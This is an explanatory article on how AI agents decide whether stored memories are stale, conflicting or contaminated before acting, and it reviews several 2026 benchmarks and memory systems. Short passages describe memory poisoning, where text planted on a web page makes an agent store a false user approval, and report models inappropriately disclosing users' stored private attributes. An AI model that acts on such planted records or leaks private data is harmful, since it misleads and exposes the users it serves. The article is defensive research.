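# Memory governance for AI agents: deciding whether a stored memory can be trusted before acting on it

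## How agents store and reuse memory, and where a check can sit

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It reads messages and files, and it uses other programs, called tools, to book, buy, send and delete things. Many agents keep records between sessions and act on them weeks later. Memory governance, in its runtime sense, means deciding whether such a record is reliable enough for the action the agent is about to take. A record can fail that test simply because it is out of date. An agent that stored a customer's address in spring will book a courier to that address in autumn, even if the customer has moved.

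*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) adopts the standard textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. That includes both warehouse robots and programs that manage email. Research on memory governance mostly concerns software agents, whose sensors are text inputs and whose actuators are tool calls.

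Without an added memory system, an AI agent carries nothing from one session to the next. Ordinary use does not change the model's weights (the numbers set during training), and the context window (the text the model can read at one time) starts afresh with each session. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary technical report from IBM, gives the example of a coding assistant that spends an hour discovering a required build flag and has to discover it again next time. Developers therefore add a store that keeps information between sessions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all support memory across sessions, according to *PersistBench* (2026).

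Developers could put an agent's experience into the model itself through further training, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists the drawbacks: heavy computation, the risk that new learning destroys old abilities, and no reliable way to roll back an error. A fact stored in the weights, such as a user's birthday, is also hard to audit or delete because nobody can locate it. Now that context windows have grown so long, a developer might instead feed the agent its whole history at each step. DeChant doubts that this will be enough, because rereading everything is inefficient, an agent that works for decades would outgrow any window, and models have tended to perform worse on very long inputs.

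The last of those reasons is the most likely to weaken as models improve, but there is some evidence for it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, cites MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, on which replacing an active memory with a long context alone cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%. Newer models may narrow that gap, but they would still need somewhere to keep a single fact that a person can inspect, correct or delete. Most deployed agents use an external store for that reason.

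Each item in the store is a memory record, which holds a fact, a preference, an instruction or a lesson. Some records are close to verbatim, while others are conclusions the agent has drawn. In one of Du's examples, a user corrects a date format three times and the agent condenses the corrections into a preference for DD/MM/YYYY. To question that conclusion later, someone needs its provenance, which is stored information about who or what supplied the record, when, and which other records the agent derived it from.

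### The loop of writing, retrieving and acting

Du states the working of such an agent in two lines:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t\big)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

The subscript *t* counts steps. At each step the agent receives an input *x*, which may be a user's message, a sensor reading or the result of a tool call. *M* is the whole memory store at that step, and the retrieval function *R* takes the store and the current input and returns a few records. The agent's active goals are *g*. The policy *π*, in practice the language model with its prompt, takes all of this and produces the action *a*. The model's weights, *θ*, have no subscript *t* because they stay the same from step to step.

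The second line describes what happens afterwards. The environment returns feedback *o*, sometimes with a reward-like signal *r*, such as a mark for success or failure. The update function *U* combines these with the input and the action to produce the store for the next step. In a well-designed system, *U* appends, summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes.

A user gives a delivery agent a shipping address, and *U* writes a record. Two months later the user asks the agent to send something. *R* finds the address, *π* puts it into a call to the courier's booking system, and the booking goes through. *U* may then store a note that the delivery was arranged successfully. That note looks like support for the address, but it shows only that the courier's system accepted the booking. Du warns that what an agent stores shapes what it does, which in turn shapes what it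 stores next, and that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps.

Neither equation includes the true state of the world. Du compares *M* to a belief state, which in decision theory is an internal summary that stands in for a reality the decision-maker cannot observe directly. If the user moves house and no input mentions it, neither equation changes the record. *R* takes only the store and the input as arguments. The agent searches its memory before choosing an action, so the search cannot account for how much harm that action would do if the record were wrong.

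### Relevance and reliability

Most memory stores retrieve records by similarity. The system converts each record into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and texts about similar things get embeddings that are close together. It converts the request in the same way and returns the records with the nearest embeddings, usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A high score is decent evidence that a record is about the same subject as the request, but no evidence that the record is current.

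*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested memory retrieval on real facts that had changed, such as sports teams, employers and heads of government. Suppose an agent has stored that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and, later, that he rides for TotalEnergies. When asked which team he rides for now, the agent finds that both records contain his name and match the question about equally well. Over 468 test questions, similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53.0% of the time and the current one 46.4%, even though nobody had tampered with the store. Keyword search ranked an outdated version first for 59.2% of questions.

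A better similarity threshold would probably not help, because contradictions can be about as similar to the original statement as restatements are. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) compares "the service runs on port 8000" with a later record that has 8080 instead. Only the number changes, while a faithful rewording may change most of the words. In Yadav's test, contradictions had a mean similarity of 0.812 to the original statement, and restatements had 0.800. The test was small (98 pairs, 22 of them contradictions) and Yadav develops a product that addresses the problem, so the slightly higher average for contradictions deserves little weight. The closeness of the two averages is more useful, and it fits Murshed's larger result.

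A false address for the right person matches a request as closely as the correct one, so a close match doesn't show that a memory is true. Provenance helps someone judge how far to trust a memory, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning* notes that source, date and scope "do not prove that a memory is true". For example, an address that came directly from the user may still contain a mistyped postcode.

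Permission also matters, because a record can be fit for one use and unfit for another. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) considers claims that an agent picks up from a web page, which the agent may report to the user but may not adopt as the user's own preference. The same problem arises with true records. An agent filling in a loan application may have the applicant's accurate, up-to-date medical history in its store, and should leave it out. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) takes this example from CIMemories, a benchmark for such disclosures. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that frontier models disclosed stored attributes inappropriately at rates of up to 69% on that benchmark. The benchmark dates from 2025, and current models may do better.

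Retrieval by similarity can also miss records that matter. A nut allergy is relevant to a request to order satay, though the two texts share no words. *Keep It InMind* (2026) attributes a drop from 84.0% to 16.0% on its benchmark to this problem in the leading memory systems. The same systems could recall the same facts up to 100% of the time when asked for them. This limits any later check on retrieved records, because it cannot examine the ones that retrieval missed.

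### Stale, conflicting and contaminated records

A record is *stale* if it was true when it was written but no longer is. Du's example is a personal assistant that sends a birthday card to the old address of the user's former partner, relying on a record that has not changed since it was correct.

Records are *conflicting* when one contradicts another, or contradicts current evidence. Suppose the user drinks coffee black according to one record and with milk according to another. One record may be a mistake, the user's taste may have changed, or both may be right because the user drinks it black at the office and with milk at home. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning* separates these explanations because each needs a different repair: correcting the false record, marking the old one as past, or narrowing the scope of both. For the same reason, it advises against automatically preferring the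 newer record.

A *contaminated* record was false or hostile from the moment the agent wrote it. Contamination can happen without an attacker. An agent that summarises a family's group chat might store a sister's allergy as the user's own, and every later meal plan would repeat the error. Contamination is called memory poisoning when someone causes it on purpose to influence the agent's later behaviour. For example, an attacker might plant a sentence on a web page saying that the user has already approved a certain supplier, so that an agent reading the page stores this as the user's decision.

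These conditions overlap. For example, an old address stored beside a new one is both stale and conflicting. A system can often find a conflict by comparing the records it already holds, but a stale or contaminated record may look exactly like a good one if no other record contradicts it. Its age or source may give the agent reason to doubt it, but to verify it, the agent has to get fresh evidence from a tool or a person.

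### Two senses of memory governance

In much of the literature, memory governance is an organisational matter. Jayaram and colleagues use the term for the rules on who may create, approve, edit, delete or share a record, how long the system keeps it, and how an auditor can trace it. Du uses it for privacy, deletion requests and compliance with company policy. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, extend the term to the whole life of a record, including the ability to undo what an agent did because of it. They classified 435 works and found far more effort on accumulating and retrieving stored records than on governing them.

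*When to Forget* (2026) uses the term "memory governance" for the narrower question of how an agent should decide which stored memories remain trustworthy as it gains experience. The runtime decision is narrower still, because it concerns whether to trust a memory for one particular action.

A stored address can satisfy every organisational rule and still be wrong. Suppose the user consented to its storage, the company encrypted it, and the retention period has years left, but the user moved in June. A company may also have to delete a record that is accurate. The two senses of governance overlap on permission, where the organisation sets a rule on who may use a record and for what, and a runtime check has to enforce it.

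### Where a check can sit

A memory gate is a check that decides whether an agent may store, retrieve or act on a record. It can run at any of those points, and the problems it can catch depend on the information available by then.

When the agent writes a memory, the check is part of *U*. Jayaram and colleagues describe the choice as whether to add a candidate record, merge it with an existing one, replace an older one with it, quarantine it or reject it. Contamination is easiest to stop at this point, before the agent has built summaries and further records on top of it. A check here cannot catch staleness, because an address that is correct today will pass any honest inspection, and nobody yet knows what the agent will use it for.

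A check at retrieval belongs to *R*, and has the advantage that it can use the current request and how much time has passed. The system in *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) fetches candidates by similarity, then reranks them on relevance and validity. The validity score takes into account the kind of source and when the system last maintained the record. Li and colleagues filter by permission before ranking, so records that are unfit for the request are never ranked. At this stage, the agent has not yet settled what it will do with the remaining records.

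The remaining place for a check is after *π* has produced an action *a* and before the agent executes it. "Memory gate", without qualification, means this check. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) places its gate here and applies it only to actions that change something or have outside consequences, so looking up a delivery time needs no check. For a courier booking, the gate works out the action's premises, which are the propositions that must be true for it to be correct, permitted and safe. Two examples are that the recipient lives at this address and that the user authorised the expense. A record that the user likes brown wrapping paper may be relevant to the request, but the address does not depend on it, so the gate can ignore it when checking the address. The gate can then let the agent use the address record, warn, ask or block.

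A gate this late delays consequential actions and leaves the bad record in the store. It also does nothing for an agent that only answers a question from a poisoned record, which is Li and colleagues' objection to defences that guard only actions. Their system checks permission at retrieval and again at the tool call. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a general reason for checking at more than one point: an attacker can plant a record at the write stage that does no damage until execution, and the best place to intervene may be some other stage.

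### One address, two parcels

Only the late gate can take the action into account, and Wang and colleagues show why that matters with a single record. An agent has stored X as the shipping address. The user supplied it sixty days ago, nothing contradicts it, and the record has a confidence of 0.72. The agent is about to send either routine printed documents or a high-value item to X, depending on the version of the example.

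The record is identical in both versions. Wang and colleagues hold that the agent should ship the documents without checking, because a check would be more trouble than a mistake. For the valuable parcel, it should confirm the address first and abstain (decline to ship) if it cannot get confirmation. A score based on the record alone is the same for both shipments, so it cannot distinguish them. It can still estimate how likely the address is to be wrong, but the harm a mistake would do has to be estimated from other information. The point at which asking becomes worthwhile can then be calculated from the likelihood and the harm.

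The example depends on the documents being of no interest to a stranger. If the envelope held a payslip, a wrong address would do more harm, even though the stored record would be the same.

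## Stale and conflicting memories

The easiest change for an agent to handle is an explicit replacement, such as "I've moved, my address is now Y", because the message makes clear which stored fact to replace. Other records expire without any message. "The user is in Lisbon until Friday" becomes false on Saturday, and an agent that stored the end date can retire the record by checking the current date, but most facts about a person come without an end date.

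A new observation can also undermine an old record without mentioning it. This is implicit invalidation, which Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, study under the name "implicit conflict". In their example, a user says that they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later the same user mentions breaking a leg at basketball and asks how to recover. The second message contains nothing about bicycles or commuting, but an agent that then plans a week of cycling has made a mistake. Their definition has two conditions, of which the first is:

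$$m_n \models_K \neg v_o(a)$$

Here $m_n$ is the new message, $K$ is general knowledge, and $v_o(a)$ is the old value of some attribute $a$ of the user, such as how they get to work. The first condition is that the new message and general knowledge together imply that the old value no longer holds. The second is that no message since the one that gave the old value has stated this outright.

Sometimes the old and new messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lived in Seattle and is now setting up utilities in a Portland flat has probably moved. In the cycling case, the new message reports a change in the user's health, which also affects how they commute. The cycling record will probably be right again once the leg heals, so deleting it would also be a mistake.

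### What a move to another city changes

Suppose an agent has worked with a user for a year and stores six facts about them: they live in Sydney, commute by ferry, want a reminder to leave at 7:40, have a shortlist of restaurants near home, like Thai food, and are allergic to nuts. The user then writes, "The movers reach my San Francisco flat on Thursday. Can you find someone to put up shelves?"

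The message replaces the home city, though the user never says "I no longer live in Sydney". It also makes the ferry record very doubtful, and therefore the reminder too. The restaurants may all still be open and excellent, but they are no use for dinner on Friday. The message doesn't affect the taste for Thai food or the allergy.

Sorting the records by their similarity to the new message would not give this result. "Likes Thai food" is much more similar to the restaurant shortlist than to anything about removal vans, yet it is the one to keep. The agent also has no replacement for the ferry record, because the user has not said how they will get to work in San Francisco. For now, it can only store that the commute is unknown.

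### The STALE benchmark

Chao and colleagues published STALE in May 2026 to measure whether models detect changes of this kind. For each case, a language model generates a fictional person and a statement that establishes one of 104 attributes, such as bedtime, debt or means of transport. A model then writes a later statement that undermines the first without negating it or reusing its objects. An automated judge rejects pairs that are implausible, don't conflict or conflict too obviously, and human experts review and edit the rest. The researchers expand both statements into conversations and place them among unrelated chats, for a total of up to 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

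Each of the 400 cases has three questions. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumes the old fact, as in a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third is an ordinary request that mentions neither the old fact nor the new one, such as a request for a commuting plan for the week. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the percentage correct when both messages concern the same attribute, and the second is the percentage correct when a change to one attribute affects another.

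| System | Asked directly | Old fact taken for granted | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models reading the history** | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.0 / 25.0 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 42.0 / 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
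| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.0 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 7.5 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 20.5 / 9.0 | 1.5 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 6.5 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10.5 / 5.5 | 1.5 / 5.0 | 8.0 / 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.5 / 6.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.0 / 0.0 | 2.6 |
| **Memory systems using GPT-4o-mini** | | | | |
| CUPMem | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |
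| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17.0 / 3.5 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 22.0 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| LiCoMemory | 15.5 / 1.5 | 0.5 / 1.5 | 22.5 / 4.0 | 7.6 |
| Zep | 10.0 / 3.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 19.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 |
| A-Mem | 13.5 / 8.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 7.5 / 1.5 | 5.1 |

The best existing system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2%. Chao and colleagues' own prototype, CUPMem, scored 68.0%. The table includes no models released since May, so newer ones may well do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score may also be inflated, because it wrote the questions and Flash-Lite, a smaller model in the same family, graded the answers. The grader agreed with human judges 95.8% of the time, which limits how much biased grading could have raised the score.

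The pattern across the columns interests me less than it should interest anyone designing a memory gate.

Gemini 3.1 Pro spotted 92% of the same-attribute changes when asked directly, but objected only 30% of the time when the question presupposed the old fact. An agent's own plan usually presupposes its records in the same way. For example, "send the parcel to X" presupposes that the user lives at X. Checking separately with "does the user still live at X?" puts the question in the form that models answer best.

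Some of the cases are debatable. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, and the benchmark treats the Portland record as invalid. The user could be on holiday, so an agent about to ship something would sensibly ask whether they have moved.

Most of the memory systems did no better than GPT-4o-mini reading the history by itself. Chao and colleagues found that LightMem, the best of the existing systems, included the new evidence among the 20 records it retrieved for 77.5% of the direct questions, but ranked the old evidence first 88.2% of the time. The problem began earlier, when LightMem stored the new evidence. Its search for related records found the old one in 60.5% of cases, but it flagged only 3.3% of those old records as needing an update.

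CUPMem requires a model to judge every old record that a new conversation might affect. The model keeps the record, marks it stale, replaces it or marks the current value as unknown. It also searches related areas of the user's life, so it checks routines after news of an injury. Only records that survive this check can be used as current facts in an answer. CUPMem is weak on ordinary requests, scoring 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also relies on a list of life areas that its designers fixed in advance. *TRACE* (2026) later ran CUPMem with a Qwen model on a group of 20 spreading changes, where it scored 81.67% and used about 2.1 million tokens per case.

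### When the old record sits beside the new one

An agent that retrieves an up-to-date memory may still answer wrongly if it also retrieves the outdated one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues tested this in October 2026 in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, using numbered statements from MemoryAgentBench, a public benchmark for agent memory. They told the models in the prompt that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced lower-numbered ones. For each of 74 questions, they showed a model the newest answer and three unrelated facts. They then replaced one unrelated fact with the obsolete answer and asked again.

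Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6%, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 new errors, the models gave the obsolete answer. The number of statements stayed at four, so extra length cannot explain the drop.

Showing Qwen2.5 more retrieved text made it less accurate. On a history of about 6,000 tokens, its accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the limit on retrieved text rose from 64 tokens to 512, although the newest statement was present every time. On a 32,000-token history, accuracy fell from 69% to 58%.

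The result is harder to interpret because the statements are synthetic. In one, the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* changes from Pierre Beaumarchais to Thomas Kyd. Beaumarchais did write it, so a model that gives the obsolete answer may be relying on its training over the prompt. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Training would not favor a user's old address in the same way, because the address was not in its training data. The researchers also tested only two fairly small models from one family.

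Murshed's test on real facts supports the same conclusion, though. Sorting the two closest matches by date put a current record first for 92.5% of questions, up from 46.4%, but left the old version in the retrieved text. One of the two models reading that text did worse than it had without the sorting. In another comparison, two memory policies returned the same top record for all 468 questions, but one also returned old versions further down. With no dates shown, those old versions lowered the two models' accuracy by 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points. Moving an old record down the list is therefore a poor substitute for keeping it out of the text the model reads.

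### Following a change through dependent records

Keeping old records out is harder when one change affects several of them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, use the example of a move from Sydney to San Francisco to motivate a system that stores which records depend on which. Truth maintenance systems, an AI technique from the 1970s, used a similar idea. They recorded the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew it when a reason failed.

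PACMI treats the store as a graph, with records as points and dependencies as arrows. A "supports" arrow runs from a record to a claim that depends on it, and a "used-by" arrow from a record to a decision or recommendation that used it. In the example, the home record supports the ferry record, the 7:40 reminder used the ferry record, and the restaurant shortlist used the home record.

When new evidence arrives, PACMI picks up to six candidate records, mainly by similarity, and a language model labels how the evidence relates to each one: duplicate, refinement, update, contradiction, compatible at a different time, or unrelated. Only an update or a contradiction can set off a cascade, in which PACMI follows the arrows outwards from the replaced record and gives each record it reaches a new state based on the type of arrow.

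| Record | Depends on | State after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Sydney | nothing | Superseded |
| Commutes by ferry | home record (supports) | Needs verification |
| Reminder at 7:40 | ferry record (used-by) | Historical only |
| Restaurants near home | home record (used-by) | Historical only |
| Likes Thai food | nothing | Active |
| Allergic to nuts | nothing | Active |

If two chains of arrows reach the same record, the record gets whichever state is further from active. PACMI keeps the original text throughout, so it can still answer "Where did I live last year?" For a question about the present, it adds 0.12 to the retrieval score of an active record and 0.04 to one that needs verification, and it subtracts 0.10 from a historical record and 0.22 from a superseded one. For a question about the past, historical and superseded records get the 0.12 instead. Before PACMI answers,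 a model also checks whether the question assumes a superseded fact. If it does, PACMI adds the old and current facts to the prompt.

PACMI labels the record "needs verification" and lowers its score slightly, but does not verify it, so the agent could still plan a journey around the ferry. A memory gate could use the label to make the agent ask for confirmation first.

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each. It answered 99% correctly, against 90% for the strongest alternative, a system modelled on A-Mem. On questions that assumed an outdated fact, PACMI scored 97% and the alternative 71%. Both answered all the other questions correctly. Another system answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, because it rewrote old records in place and so lost the answers.

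Removing the cascade affected PACMI's answers less than removing the check on the question's assumptions. Without the cascade, PACMI made 11 errors in 300 instead of 3, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.057). Without the check, it made 50 errors on the 100 questions that contained an outdated assumption. The cascade had little chance to help in this test because each case had only six old records and the model could read five entries at a time. The model usually saw the new evidence regardless of the labels. A store with thousands of records would test the cascade more fairly.

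The larger gap is that people specified the dependencies between records. The benchmark supplies them all, and PACMI does not infer them from the records' text. The cases also include no record that depends on an outdated one but remains true, such as a job that the user keeps after moving, so they cannot show whether the cascade marks too many records as unreliable. As described, the system may also mark too few, because it never treats a record that depends on another as the direct target of new evidence. If the Sydney user stopped taking the ferry and bought a car without moving, the home record would not change, so nothing would trigger the cascade to update the ferry record.

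### Age limits, latest value and model judgement

Most systems use simpler rules, such as an age limit that retires a record or lowers its rank after a set time. An age limit takes little compute because it ignores the record's content, but for the same reason it can discard a nut allergy that is still true after twenty years and keep a home address that changed the day after the agent stored it. On a set of MemoryAgentBench conflicts, *TEPA* (2026) reports 51% accuracy for a method based on recency in time and 89% for keeping the last value written for each fact. Age works better as one input to a trust score than as a rule on its own.

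*FadeMem* (2026) uses age to settle contradictions. Once a model has found that a new record contradicts an old one, the system weakens the old one by a factor that depends on the gap between the two dates:

$$v \leftarrow v \cdot \exp\!\big(-\rho \cdot \mathrm{clip}(\Delta/W,\,0,\,1)\big)$$

Here $v$ is the older record's strength, $\Delta$ is the gap in days, $W$ sets the time window, and $\rho$ sets how strongly the older record is suppressed. The clip keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. If a user corrects a mistyped address a minute later, $\Delta$ is almost zero, so the factor is almost 1 and the wrong address keeps nearly all its strength.

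"Latest value wins" handles that correction properly and is a strong rule for explicit replacements. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, implemented it as a fixed program with no learning and found that it answered 80.25% of MemoryAgentBench's conflict questions. Many of the remaining failures came from errors in the benchmark. For 67 questions, the official answer depended on a statement that a newer one had replaced, so a system that followed the benchmark's own rule would be marked wrong.

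The rule depends on recognizing when two records describe the same fact. Murshed tried a version that matched records by a person's full name, and it put the current value first 97.2% of the time. When later records used short forms ("Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard"), the figure fell to 16.9%. A matcher with a list of the possible short forms recovered much of the loss, reaching 77.6%.

Other failures are harder to repair because the last record written is not always the right one to use. It may describe an earlier event, as when a user uploads an old letter. It may also be less reliable than the record it replaces, or true for only two weeks. In cases of implicit invalidation, there may be no new value. For example, a user's message about movers may mean that their stored commute is out of date, but it does not include the new commute.

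A language model can use context that the simple rules ignore, which detecting implicit invalidation seems to require. The STALE results show how unreliable that judgement can be when the model isn't asked for it directly. Models do better on a narrower task. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, gave GPT-4o-mini ten retrieved statements and compared ways of finding the current answer. The model was 67.2% accurate when it answered in one step. Accuracy rose to 76.0% when it first listed every statement that matched the question and then picked the newest, and to 78.0% when ordinary code picked the newest from the model's list.

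So the model mainly struggled to find the competing statements, and could usually compare their serial numbers once it had them. The gain did not carry over to LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories with dates instead of serial numbers, where the two-step method answered 26 of 45 questions correctly and the one-step method answered 29. Where a store has clear version numbers, it is reasonable to have a model match the records and code apply the rule.

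### Conflicts without an obvious winner

All of these rules assume that one record should take precedence. *MemConflict* (2026) distinguishes between true updates, incompatible claims, and preferences that hold under different conditions. Choosing the newer record is reliably right only for true updates.

*MoM* (2026) tested how memory systems handle conflicting claims. Two reports gave different locations for the same object, with nothing to show which was newer or more authoritative, and later evidence resolved the conflict. A system that stored only the last report gave one confident answer, which was right half the time by chance. A system that recorded both locations flagged the conflict every time it had to answer before the evidence arrived, and was 97.9% accurate afterward. Keeping both reports without a step to resolve the conflict gave 57.1% accuracy.

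An agent must notice a conflict before it can keep it open. *Memanto* (2026) looks for contradictions when the agent writes a record, and offers to replace the old record, keep it, or store both with a flag for a person to review. It finds contradictions by similarity, which Yadav's figures suggest will often confuse them with restatements. Looking for opposed wording is no better, since a detector that did this found only 18.1% of the conflicting sets of records in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026).

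If the agent must choose, it can rank its reasons. *LatticeMind* (2026) prefers the record with stronger evidence, uses recency to break a tie, and turns to a language model only if that fails too. Kumar, Ba and Pan (2026), in *MemArchitect*, propose to multiply the considerations instead:

$$\text{winner} = \max\big(\text{source authority} \times \text{recency}\big)$$

Under this rule, a recent record from a weak source can outrank an older one from a strong source. For example, the user's own statement might have an authority of 1.0 and a recency of 0.3 after some months, while a web page read today has an authority of 0.5 and a recency of 1.0. The web page scores 0.5 and the user's statement scores 0.3. Ranking the web page higher may be right for a shop's opening hours, but it is wrong for the user's date of birth.

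Kumar and colleagues list the conflict rule as planned, so their measurements say nothing about it. The rules that they did build decide which records survive and which reach the model. A forgetting curve gives each record a retrievability $R$, where $t$ is the time since its last use and $S$ is its stability:

$$R(t) = \left(1 + \frac{19}{9}\cdot\frac{t}{S}\right)^{-1}$$

A background process deletes records once $R$ falls below 0.3, when $t$ is about 1.1 times $S$. It condenses records with $R$ between 0.3 and 0.7 into general facts. Each use of a record raises its $S$, which postpones deletion. A second model rejects retrieved records that are not relevant enough to the question, and the system ranks the rest by similarity, retrievability and a utility score $U$.

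Kumar and colleagues call the utility score $U$ a trust score, but it measures a record's use. It moves about 60% of the way towards 1 each time the system infers from shared words that the record contributed to an answer. A record that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.8 after one use and 0.92 after two. An outdated address that the agent keeps using would therefore gain both utility and stability, although nobody has confirmed it.

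They tested MemArchitect on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, against two other memory systems. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model it beat SimpleMem on all four types of question, for example by 95.3% to 56.1% on questions about time. With Llama-3.1-8B it faced MemOS, which keeps everything, and the results were mixed:

| Question type | MemOS | MemArchitect |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 74.0% | 53.2% |
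| Several facts combined | 36.0% | 40.1% |
| Time | 72.0% | 27.1% |
| Open domain | 45.0% | 56.3% |

Pruning caused the 44.9-point loss on time questions, because the forgetting curve deletes details that come up only once, such as dates. Kumar and colleagues report an average gain of 7.45 points, but that figure pools both comparisons. Against MemOS alone, the average of the four scores falls from 56.8% to 44.2%. The same small models also graded the answers, which is a reason for caution about the scores near 95%.

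### One bad record or many

Sometimes an agent learns that a record was wrong only after acting on it. Suppose the agent never received the message about the movers and sends a parcel to Sydney, and the user complains two days later. If the agent then distrusts only the address, it will go on to suggest the ferry and the restaurants, and the user will complain about each of those too. If it distrusts everything it has stored about the user, it will also doubt the nut allergy, which the move didn't affect.

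Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RegimeCouncil*, built a system that keeps both policies available and chooses between them. For each past episode it compares how useful the answer was with the memory and without it:

$$d = u_{\text{mem}} - u_0$$

A positive $d$ means the memory helped, and a negative $d$ means it did harm. Comparing against $u_0$, the score without the memory, matters because an answer can fail for reasons unrelated to memory. To get $u_0$, the system can generate a second answer in the background without the memory and score it against the same feedback. It can also estimate the difference without a second answer by occasionally using or withholding memory at random.

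A Local Advisor uses only the latest result for the fact in question and recommends the memory if it helped that time. A Global Advisor adds up the 32 most recent results across all facts and recommends the memory if the total is positive. When they disagree, a Meta Governor follows the Local Advisor unless the Global Advisor would have done strictly better over the last eight episodes with feedback.

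In the Sydney case, the Local Advisor recommends against using the stored address as soon as the user complains. The Global Advisor's recommendation may not change yet, because one failure among 32 results barely affects the total. If the stored facts about the ferry and the restaurants also fail, and few other records have helped recently, the total becomes negative and the Global Advisor recommends against using any stored facts.

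Kang and colleagues first tested RegimeCouncil on 16 changing facts from LongMemEval, with dates removed so that the models could not identify old records from the text. RegimeCouncil was right in 82.9% to 87.3% of the episodes in which the advisors disagreed, 5.2 to 7.3 percentage points above the better single advisor. The gain over all episodes was about 2 points. The gain on disagreements was 7.2 to 18.1 points for real changes recorded in Wikidata and Wikipedia tables.

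When many facts went stale together, RegimeCouncil was right in 94.2% of disagreements between its Local and Global Advisors. A simpler design that consulted the Global Advisor only when the Local Advisor had no clear evidence was right in 66.3%, because it kept trusting facts that had worked before the shift. However, a rule that followed whichever advisor had done better recently also reached 94.2%. Across the 30 main tests, that rule was about as accurate as RegimeCouncil (71.7% against 71.6%), but RegimeCouncil had fewer harmful uses of stale memory (707 against 746 in 33,792 episodes).

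The standard version withholds a memory when it has no clear result for that fact, so it does poorly when feedback is slow. With 16 facts, it lost its lead over the better single advisor, trailing by 1.2 points when feedback took eight episodes to arrive and by 24.4 points when it took 96. A variant that defers to the Global Advisor when there is no clear result still led by 6.2 points at 96 episodes, but with slightly more harmful uses.

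RegimeCouncil doesn't record which facts depend on which, so it can target only one fact or the whole store. PACMI's dependency arrows would mark the ferry and restaurant memories as affected by the move and leave the allergy alone, but only if someone had drawn them. PACMI also has to be told about the move, whereas RegimeCouncil can respond to complaints, though these come after the damage. Withholding a record is a complete remedy only when the agent can do the task without it. An agent that stops trusting the Sydney address still has to ask the user where to send the next parcel.

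## Contaminated memories and the checks meant to keep them out

A contaminated record was false from the start, so watching for later changes will not expose it. Sometimes the error is accidental. For example, a biography may say that Alice graduated in 2012, but the language model that extracts facts for storage writes 2015. Zhang and Li (2026) point out in *ConsistencyGate* that the wrong year is as new and as relevant as the right one, so a system that chooses what to keep by novelty or relevance cannot distinguish them.

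They measure the problem with the contamination rate, which is the number of false records divided by the number of all records:

$$\rho = \frac{|\{m \in M : \mathrm{Verify}(m) = \mathrm{False}\}|}{|M|}$$

Here $M$ is the store, $m$ is one record, and Verify compares the record with the text the agent took it from. A store of 200 records, 10 of them false, has a contamination rate of 5%. Researchers can calculate this rate in a test because they know the right answers, but for a deployed agent, somebody would have to audit the records.

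Here, a record is "false" only if its source doesn't support it, so if an agent accurately copies a lie from a web page, the record counts as correct.

### Checking a record against its source

ConsistencyGate is a check at the write stage. The agent reads a passage and extracts candidate facts. For each candidate, the gate gives a language model the candidate and the passage, and requests a score from 0 (the passage contradicts it) to 1 (the passage fully supports it). It repeats the request $K$ times and averages the scores:

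$$\hat{p}(m \mid c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

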